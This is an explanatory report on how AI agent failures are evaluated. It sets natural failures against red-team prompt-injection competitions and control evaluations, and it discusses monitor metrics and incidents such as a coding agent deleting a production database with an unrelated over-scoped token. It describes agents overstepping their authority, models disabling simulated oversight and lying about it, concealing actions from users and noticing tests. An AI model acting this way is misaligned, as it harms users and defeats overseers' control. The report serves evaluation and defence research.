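# Red-team attacks and naturally occurring failures in datasets for evaluating AI agents

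## Two kinds of agent failure and how each is tested

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (a program for running typed commands), a database or an email account. Whereas a chatbot produces text for somebody to read, an agent can delete files, send messages and spend money, often with nobody looking at each step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, points out that agent failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene.

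Evaluators look for that harm in two ways. Reliability evaluations measure how often an agent fails in ordinary work. Red-team and control evaluations measure how much harm a deliberate attacker could do despite the safeguards around the agent. A red team is a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses. Both kinds of evaluation produce percentages, often for the same agents and the same sort of damage, so readers easily confuse them.

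For example, an engineer might ask an agent to tidy a test server that has two storage volumes with similar names, one holding scratch files and the other holding the only copy of a customer database. The agent deletes the database. It may have done so by mistake, because it misread the list of volumes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example of agent failure, in which a model makes something up, makes a wrong tool call as a result, and the wrong call influences later steps. Here the agent might go on to report, correctly, that the server now has plenty of free space. Alternatively, the agent may have deleted the database on purpose, because somebody had steered it into doing so or because the model was working towards an end that the engineer did not share. The command and the damage are the same in both cases.

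### What a run leaves behind

The main evidence is the transcript, the full record of one agent run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and distinguishes five kinds of content that a log may hold: the state of the agents and the workflow, inputs and results, quantities such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The final message alone would be poor evidence about the test server, since the agent would probably write "the server is tidy" whether or not the run went well. The tool calls show which volume the agent deleted, and a record of permissions would show whether it was allowed to delete it.

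Wang and colleagues warn that even a detailed log may be insufficient evidence. The transcript can show that the agent deleted the database without showing why. The agent's written reasoning is of limited help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models gave a logical argument for an answer they had actually taken from a hint. Similarly, an agent that wrote "this volume looks unused" may have deleted it for a different reason.

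A widely used agent produces too many transcripts for people to read them all, so software reads many of them. A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions and scores how suspicious or harmful they look. If it works during the run, the system can hold a high-scoring action, such as the delete command, until the engineer approves it. An LLM judge is a language model that labels transcripts against a written rubric, for instance "did the agent delete anything that the user wanted to keep?" One model could do both jobs, but a monitor's score can trigger an intervention, while a judge's label is usually added to a count, even when the label is wrong.

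### The average case and the worst case

A natural failure is a harmful or unauthorized action that nobody instructed, trained or provoked the agent to take. Deleting the wrong volume by mistake is a natural failure, and so is deleting it on purpose if the purpose arose in the model without anyone putting it there. The definition depends on where the behaviour came from rather than on the agent's intentions, which can rarely be determined from a transcript. One common type is overreach, in which an agent doing a harmless task takes an action outside what the user authorized. Some papers call this overeager behaviour. For example, an agent might clear the scratch volume as asked, then also remove the old backups to free more space.

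An attack policy is a strategy that a red team builds to cause as much harm as possible despite the safeguards. The attacker may be an outsider or the agent itself. In a prompt injection, for example, an outsider places malicious instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the agent itself were trying to cause harm. The Singapore Consensus defines control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and it separately discusses systems that may actively undermine these efforts. Control evaluation results can inform a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, though the International AI Safety Report describes AI control as a nascent field.

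A reliability evaluation tries to estimate how likely an agent is to fail on a job drawn at random from its deployment distribution, the mix of tasks, users and tool states that it meets in real use. For the tidying agent, this is the share of all its future jobs in which it deletes something it should have kept. Servers with confusing volume names affect this share in proportion to how common they are.

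A red team tries to find the worst case, meaning the most damage an attacker could do with any available strategy before the safeguards stop it. The worst case does not depend on how often attacks occur. In practice, a red team can report only on the strategies it thought of. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, so the damage they achieve is best read as a lower bound on the worst case.

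Tests of the two kinds of failure can also count failures differently. The International AI Safety Report charts the share of prompt injections that succeed within ten attempts. If an attack works on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, it works at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it has no obvious counterpart for a tidying job that an engineer requests once.

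Researchers disagree somewhat about how different the two questions are. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes fundamentally between whether somebody can coerce an agent into harm and whether the agent fails spontaneously in harmless use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI call the goals of pre-release testing intertwined. Evaluators want to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that real traffic would almost never produce, and also to learn which misbehaviours will appear after release and how often. Both descriptions seem right, since the questions are different but developers have often used a single collection of prompts to study both. Williams and colleagues argue that such collections are poorly suited to forecasting, because many of the prompts were chosen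 because they are difficult, severe or adversarial.

### From natural to constructed failures

Most datasets fall somewhere between naturally occurring failures and fully designed attacks. Asking who chose the task and who chose the behaviour helps to place a dataset in this range.

The most natural failures are those found in real use, where users chose the tasks for their own reasons and nobody chose the behaviour. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* bases its taxonomy partly on incidents that people had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. An incident report is strong evidence that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, but reports are weak evidence of how often it happens, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong and people report only what they notice and care about. For example, people will probably report the loss of a customer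 database but may not report the loss of a temporary storage volume. Complete logs of an agent's use are better for estimating frequency because they include the uneventful runs.

A benchmark is a standardized set of tasks for measuring and comparing systems. Evaluators choose the tasks, but the agent decides how to act. The number of runs is known exactly, but it is harder to tell whether the tasks resemble real work. The Singapore Consensus reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks they do reliably. Some of the artificiality may come from the tools. A benchmark can give the agent a real but isolated computer, or it can use an emulated sandbox, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools and makes up their outputs. A server or customer database in an emulated sandbox exists only as text that the model generates.

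Agents can also notice that they are being tested. The Singapore Consensus describes how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). A low failure count may therefore partly reflect a model behaving better because it recognises the test, though some benchmark failures may still be natural.

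Evaluators can look for failures without requesting harmful behaviour. They choose harmless tasks that are likely to bring a failure out, such as tidying a server whose scratch volume and database have almost identical names. Any resulting failure is still the agent's own behaviour, but strictly speaking it is no longer natural, since someone arranged the provocation. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations use a related kind of selection, though not for harmlessness. They consist of real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. If the tidying agent fails on 30% of a set chosen this way, that figure is not an estimate of its failure rate on ordinary servers. The transcript of such a run might look no different from an accident in real use, which is one reason a dataset needs a record of how its tasks were obtained.

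Fault injection introduces an error during a run and can leave the task unchanged. For example, an evaluator gives the agent an ordinary cleanup task and, partway through, makes a tool return an out-of-date list of volumes. The agent still chooses how to respond, and may check the list again or delete volumes without checking. In a more intrusive version, the evaluator replaces one of the agent's own steps with a wrong one. Because the evaluator has then chosen the harmful action too, the test can measure only whether the agent or a monitor notices it afterwards. Fault injection is useful for studying how mistakes spread from step to step, because the evaluator knows where the error entered, but it doesn't measure how often such errors occur without intervention.

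Prompted misbehaviour occurs when an agent misbehaves because evaluators told it to. For example, they might instruct it to tidy a server and destroy the database along the way. This is an easy way to obtain transcripts of misbehaviour, which are otherwise scarce, and test whether a monitor recognizes them. However, a model following such an instruction is poor evidence that it would do the same thing unasked.

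It is not always clear whether a test provokes a failure or simply gives the model a task. The International AI Safety Report describes laboratory work in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The instruction pushed the models towards these actions without naming them, so a count of such runs would be weak evidence of what the same models do when an engineer asks them to tidy a server.

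Attack policies are at the constructed end of the range. The red team chooses the behaviour and refines it until it does as much harm as the team can achieve with the safeguards in place. The team usually chooses the setting too, although in a prompt injection an ordinary user may supply the task while the attacker supplies the hidden instruction. Repeated refinement against the safeguards distinguishes an attack policy from prompted misbehaviour. A model that merely follows an order to misbehave may do so clumsily, so catching it is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a more determined attacker.

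### Four numbers from ten runs

In this invented example, the agent tidies ten servers. A monitor scores each run from 0 to 100 and flags any that score 50 or more. An engineer then inspects every server.

| Run | What the agent did | Engineer's verdict | Monitor's score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted temporary files | Harmless | 5 | No |
| 2 | Cleared a cache | Harmless | 10 | No |
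| 3 | Deleted the customer database | Bad | 90 | Yes |
| 4 | Compressed old logs | Harmless | 15 | No |
| 5 | Deleted a scratch volume, as asked | Harmless | 70 | Yes |
| 6 | Removed an unused program | Harmless | 20 | No |
| 7 | Emptied the trash folder | Harmless | 8 | No |
| 8 | Overwrote another team's settings | Bad | 40 | No |
| 9 | Restarted the server, as asked | Harmless | 30 | No |
| 10 | Listed the files and deleted nothing | Harmless | 2 | No |

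The base rate is the share of runs in the deployment distribution that contain a given failure. If the failure is any damage to something the agent should have left alone, two of the ten runs contain it, which suggests a base rate of 20%. This estimate holds only if the ten servers were drawn at random from real use. If an evaluator picked them for their confusing names, the 20% applies only to that selection. Even with a random draw, ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%.

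The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. Of the two bad runs, it flags run 3 and misses run 8, so the rate is 50%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. It flags one of the eight, run 5, so this rate is 12.5%. Both rates depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers it from 50 to 40, the monitor also flags run 8, and the true positive rate rises to 100% with no new false alarms. With most real monitors, lowering the threshold enough to catch more bad runs also adds false alarms.

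AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a monitor's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad run above a random harmless one. Two bad runs and eight harmless runs make 16 pairs. Run 3 scores above all eight harmless runs, and run 8 scores above all of them except run 5, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Perfect separation would give 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

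Even with an AUROC of 0.94, the workload of reviewing a monitor's flags depends heavily on the base rate of bad runs. If the threshold stays at 50 and only one run in 10,000 is bad, the AUROC and the true and false positive rates are unchanged. Among 100,000 runs, 10 are then bad, and the monitor flags 5 of them. It also flags 12.5% of the 99,990 harmless runs, or about 12,500. A person reviewing the flags would find one real failure in about every 2,500.

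The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge that counts failures. If the judge recognizes all 10 bad runs in 100,000 but wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones, it will report about 1,010 failures, roughly a hundred times the true number. Williams and colleagues use language models as graders, and they therefore say that their published rates refer to the outputs of a fixed measurement procedure, which they have validated but which may be imperfect. They also count failures per 100,000 turns of conversation rather than per run. If each run lasts 50 turns and the failures are independent, one failure per 100,000 turns comes to about 50 per 100,000 runs.

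The 50% true positive rate also depends on the kind of failure being tested, which the table doesn't show. Both bad runs are blunders, made with no effort to avoid notice. If a red team had written those two runs, the same monitor might have scored them quite differently, and the rate would have measured how well it detects attacks.

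## A red-teaming competition with 1.8 million attacks

For a month in the spring of 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for prize money by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 language models. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. The researchers then built a benchmark from the results, on which the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The two rates differ because of which attacks the researchers kept and how they counted successes.

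### Who attacked, and what counted as a success

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition on its public website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The sponsors included several of the companies whose models were attacked and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Prizes totaled $171,800. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave the participant a goal that broke those rules. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to obtain somebody else's records. In another scenario, the goal was to make a calendar assistant delete all of its user's events for the year. Some participants attacked directly, by writing to the agent as its user, and others indirectly, by planting text in material that the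 agent would read. Zou and colleagues call both "prompt injection".

Programs checked the agents' tool calls, and LLM judges read the transcripts when a program could not decide whether an attack had succeeded. Participants could appeal decisions, ultimately to a person at the UK institute. The judges still made mistakes in the attackers' favour. For example, one scenario required an agent to knowingly break a legal price cap on insulin, but the judges accepted a run in which the agent believed the price was legal. The researchers do not estimate how many of the 60,000 successes were wrongly accepted, though they applied a stricter judge before choosing attacks for the benchmark.

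The attack success rate depends on what counts as an attack. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.3%. Zou and colleagues mostly divide by user sessions instead, and their average is 12.7%, probably higher because one session can contain many attempts. Per session, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%.

Whichever denominator is used, the success rate applies only when someone attacks. Estimating how often an agent will do harm in use also requires knowing what share of its inputs contain an attack. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails a day, one email in 10,000 carries an attack, and 3.3% of attacks succeed. An attack will then succeed about once every 300 days. Of these figures, only the 3.3% comes from the competition. The share of malicious emails is harder to estimate, since it would presumably rise once attackers learned that the agent was worth attacking.

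### From 3.3% to nearly 100%

To build the benchmark, the researchers selected up to five successful attacks for each combination of scenario and model, 4,700 in all. This excluded the failed attempts, about 97% of the total. They then ran the selected attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition.

The benchmark also uses a different unit, the share of scenarios in which an agent breaks its rules at least once within a given number of queries. Agents broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with a single query, and most were close to 100% with ten. Every model in the competition would score 100% by this measure, because each failed at least once in every scenario. That is less surprising given the number of attempts, since 1.8 million spread over 22 models and 44 scenarios is roughly 1,900 for each pair.

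A follow-up competition shows how much of the gap comes from selection alone. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, once each, on every model. These succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were unchanged, so keeping only attacks that had already worked on some model raised both rates about fivefold.

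Even so, many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models those attacks had succeeded against. Some of the recorded successes were partly luck, and an attacker who keeps trying has more chances to get lucky.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

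1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 3.3%, ten attempts give about 29%, 21 attempts give slightly better than even odds, and 100 attempts give about 97%.

The similarity between that 97% and the benchmark's near-100% is mostly a coincidence. The benchmark consists of attacks that had already worked, so its starting point was 20% to 60% rather than 3.3%, and most models approached 100% after ten queries rather than a hundred.

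The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker's attempts are not. Someone who can see how an agent responds will abandon what fails and refine what nearly works, so their chance of success rises as they go and the formula underestimates it. If the measured attack success rate against a defence is 0%, the formula predicts that no number of attempts will succeed, yet Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had reported 0%. In their own competition, successes against several models sped up after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it.

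Differences between targets have the opposite effect. Whenever p varies from target to target, putting the average p into the formula gives too high an answer. For example, if one agent in 30 falls to every attack and the other 29 fall to none, the average success rate is 3.3%. After 100 attempts on each agent, still only 3.3% of the agents have failed.

Published scores can be used to check this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July 2026, has results for other models and tests. The "if independent" column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

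| Published | Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, coding scenarios | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |

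The formula overestimates success every time, so in these tests differences between the targets mattered more than anything the attackers learned. However, the attackers had limited room to learn, because the benchmarks replay a fixed set of attacks and the coding test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had tuned on the same scenarios but against earlier models. None of these rows shows what a persistent attacker could do by refining attacks on the finished model, so measuring success at the relevant number of attempts is safer than extrapolating from one attempt.

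### Scores on 2026 models

The near-100% figure applies to 2025 models. Late that year, *The Decoder* reported attack success rates of up to 92% against rivals of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026, the rate against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 0.1% on a single attempt and stayed near zero after 100, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of that model's system card. The test covered 19 scenarios and may not match the earlier one exactly, but the gap in results is too large for that to explain much of it.

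By then, Claude models had nearly saturated the benchmark, and Anthropic replaced it, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reported in August 2026. The replacement has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. According to Anthropic, attackers in July 2026 succeeded on the new benchmark within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

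This looks like real progress against known attacks, but it is less clear how far it extends to new ones. The organisers of the 2026 competition gave each company the data on attacks against its own models, so later models may have learned to resist those attacks in particular. The Opus 5 system card also gives results for another model, Claude Mythos 5. On the fixed benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time. But in a browser test with attacks by professional red-teamers and no extra safeguards, 29.7% of individual attempts succeeded.

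Even the ranking of models can depend on the attacks. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, published on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna.

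Old attacks also become less effective. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reran techniques from four earlier papers, some of which had reported success rates above 50%, and none worked in 40 attempts on newer models. Forty failures don't rule out a true success rate of several per cent, and a reproduction may be weaker than the original attack. But a success rate clearly applies only to a particular set of attacks, a model and a date. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) already lists a Gray Swan prompt-injection arena and a public bug bounty among the outside tests of the company's first open-weight model.

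### The case for testing the worst case

Suppose an agent handles email well, except that one unusual message, which turns up once in ten million ordinary emails, makes it forward its user's files to a stranger. An agent that reads 100,000 emails a year would meet this message about once a century, so a reliability evaluation could reasonably leave it out. But an attacker who discovers the message can immediately send it to everyone who uses the agent, so its rarity in ordinary use doesn't protect them.

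The attacker also chooses the harm, and so will target a valuable file, whereas an accident may delete any file, valuable or not.

Attacks are also reusable. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 benchmark attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in their competition, and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Accidental failures can also share a cause, but an attacker could deliberately use a single discovery to cause many failures at once across products from different companies.

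These arguments justify looking for the worst case even when it is improbable, but the resulting rates are not forecasts. Participants in the 2026 competition could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked some companies to switch off their usual filters. Real attackers often know much less, and Anthropic adds that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of being detected. For such reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems right for a less informed attacker with the same ideas, but an attacker with a better idea could succeed more often.

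A red-teaming competition can't rule out a better attack that no one tried. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. On that view, red-teaming is valuable mainly because it keeps finding more cases to block. Whether a model that resists these attacks also has fewer accidents is a separate question.

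### When the agent is the attacker

In both competitions, people outside the agent attacked it, whereas a control evaluation assumes that the agent itself is the attacker. The names can be confusing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a footnote warning readers not to confuse Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for sabotage by the agent.

The reasoning about worst cases also applies to control evaluations. An agent trying to cause harm would also choose when to act, so a safeguard that works on typical runs may fail on the run where the agent attacks. Fixed collections of attacks become outdated in these evaluations too.

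The attack success rates cannot be used to estimate how often a model would cause harm without an attacker, because a model that ignores every planted instruction could still pursue a harmful aim of its own.

Some safeguards are useful against both threats. Anthropic's strongest protection for browser agents combines detectors that inspect incoming material for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both on, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the agent itself were the attacker, the detectors might have no planted instructions to find. The classifier could still block a dangerous call, though the agent might know more about the classifier than an outsider would.

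The 2026 competition also came closer to a control question than its predecessor, because participants usually had to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. When they got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, its final message met the criteria for concealment about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. An overseer who read only final messages would have missed those cases, regardless of who had caused them.

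Repeated attempts help an attacker less if someone is watching. An outsider whose attack fails can often just try again, but an operator who catches an agent attempting sabotage can shut it down. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the agent caught with probability d, and otherwise has no effect, so the agent can try again. The chance that it succeeds before being caught grows with the number of attempts it has time for, but never exceeds p/(p + d). With p = 3.3% and d = 20%, that maximum is about 14%, compared with 97% for 100 unwatched attempts. The result depends as much on the monitor as on the agent, so a control evaluation has to test them together.

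## Failures recorded in real use, from a deleted database to 8,600 coding sessions

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to delete anything. The case is unusually well documented for a natural failure because the company's founder and its cloud provider both published accounts of it.

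### The PocketOS deletion

Crane, the founder, described the incident the next day in an X post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the post, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch (roughly, login details that didn't match). The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider.

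To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but anyone holding it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume with the live database and apparently its backups too. Crane says this took nine seconds. The most recent backup he could find was three months old, so he restored that and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

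Railway's account confirms the main technical points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. A person who deletes a volume through Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older API that deleted it immediately. Deleting the volume this way also made the backups look as if they were gone, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and recovered the data from its own systems.

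Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. He and Railway's chief executive both say it took 30 minutes, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. That time is counted from when the two men got in touch, about two days after the deletion.

The accounts disagree about whether tokens could be restricted and whether all the data was recovered. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, this token had far more power than its job required. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, whereas Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored it, apparently in full. Crane and Railway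 both support the Tom's Hardware account, and Techzine may have relied on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the harm to customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also mentions the loss of bookings and new sign-ups, but attributes that claim to him. None of this is implausible, but a dozen news stories that retell the same post don't independently confirm it.

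The agent's own explanation also comes from Crane's post. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. The model wrote it afterward, in answer to a question that assumed it had done wrong, so it deserves at least as much caution as the written reasoning in a transcript. The agent also admitted breaking a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The explanation may still be right. The full transcript would be better evidence, but Crane published only the command and the explanation.

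### What incident reports can show

Incident reports are good evidence of how failures happen. At PocketOS, the agent treated deletion as a reasonable way to fix a login problem, it had access to a token with excessive permissions, and Railway's older route carried out deletions without a delay. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. Railway could therefore remove much of the danger without changing the model, and it now delays deletions by programs for 48 hours as well. Evaluators can also turn such a mechanism into a test scenario for other agents.

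*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates realized harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. Its example of realized harm is an agent on the coding platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Their paper calls this a real-world exploit, but the registry lists it as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer. Counting both cases as "incidents" would combine a natural failure with the result of a red-team exercise.

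That distinction matters for a larger collection, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which covers 199 incidents:

| Kind of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on a released product | 89 | 45% |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 36% |
| Findings from vendors' own evaluations | 28 | 14% |
| Attack campaigns described in threat reports | 10 | 5% |

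The researchers' demonstrations were mostly prompt injections, while the harm in practice came mostly from the agents' own decisions. In 27 incidents agents went beyond the scope of their task, and in 25 they acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong file path, recipient or amount. Only one incident involved somebody persuading an agent to cause harm.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, which draws on 547 confirmed failures from GitHub issue trackers, similarly finds that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks rather than misuse. This is some evidence that ordinary failures matter more at present than red-team results might suggest. However, the mix of attacks and ordinary failures in both collections depends partly on where the cases came from. Security researchers get credit for demonstrating attacks, so the list of demonstrations is mostly attacks. Users go to an issue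 tracker when a tool fails, but victims of data theft may never find out, or may have legal reasons to keep quiet.

Neither collection can supply a base rate, because each records only failures and not the total number of jobs. Suppose coding agents damaged 72 users' data in a year. That would be one failure per thousand jobs if they completed 72,000 jobs, but one per million if they completed 72 million. A rise in the count also doesn't show that agents are getting worse, because the number of users may have grown faster than the number of failures.

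Publicity also affects which failures people hear about. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A hobbyist who lost a weekend's work in the same way would probably have got little attention, and a large company might have handled the loss privately.

Secondhand entries add errors of their own. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a page in the OECD's incident monitor, has a summary generated by a language model. The summary lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage but does not mention the recovery. Crane had written of a "30-hour timeline", not an outage, and his customers were working again from the old backup when he posted. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, does record that Railway helped to recover the data.

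Counts of failures from companies that sell agents, or products for securing them, need even more care because these companies have a commercial interest in how common or serious failures appear. Such counts are most useful as lists of leads. Each entry should point to a first-hand account, a log or a technical post-mortem, so that readers can check whether anyone was harmed and whether two entries describe the same event. Victims' reports of failures that happened to other people should also be treated as leads. Crane's post lists earlier failures of Cursor, including one in which a user reportedly lost a dissertation, but he was not involved in those cases and gives little detail.

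### Failures that nobody reports

People can report only the failures they notice. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how often they show any sign of noticing. It uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which other researchers replay to forecast failure rates. Users got free access to the chatbot in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations.

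After removing adversarial and explicit conversations, the researchers took a random sample of 100,000 in English and had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. Claude labeled 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. The failure was visible in 12% of these, meaning the user complained, corrected the chatbot or otherwise indicated a problem. It was invisible in 79% and mixed in 9%. One common type of invisible failure was a confident wrong answer that the user accepted. In another, the chatbot answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and neither side remarked on it.

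If those labels are right, a count of only the clearly visible failures would have included about one in eight of all failures. Potts and Sudhof checked the labels mainly by comparing the judgments of two language models, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 94% of cases when each worked from a list of signals that models had extracted from the conversation, and on 86% when they read the conversations directly. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models may make the same mistakes about what counts as a failure.

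The share of failures that are invisible also depends on conversation length. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The researchers also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. Failures became much rarer. Most of the remaining ones were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to reply.

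WildChat consists of conversations, and the share of failures that are invisible could be quite different for agents. A missing database is harder to overlook than a wrong date in an essay, but an agent may also change dozens of files that its user never opens. The study gives good reason to expect that incident reports miss many failures, but its figures can't be used to correct the count of agent failures.

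### Logs of ordinary coding work

Complete logs make it possible to calculate how often agents fail, because they also include the sessions where nothing went wrong. The largest public source for coding agents is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers who install a free tool called Entire.io can choose to have it record their agent sessions and publish them with their code on GitHub. The researchers collect these records automatically, and by September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over two million tool calls. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

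The dataset keeps growing, and its results change as it does. The version of *SWE-chat* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, had 6,000 sessions, and users had kept 44% of the code that agents produced. In the larger release, they had kept 59%, so a rate cited from SWE-chat is hard to interpret without knowing which release it came from.

The developers in SWE-chat also chose to take part. They work in public, adopted a new tool early and were willing to let strangers read their sessions. A developer who handles hospital records would probably not have joined. Even among participants, some sessions may be missing. A language model rated each recorded session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if users had abandoned 20% of all sessions without leaving a record, and those sessions scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

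*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. A failure counted only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. A language model first extracted 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass rejected almost half of them as unsupported, often because the first had flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't minded, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of these and accepted 93%.

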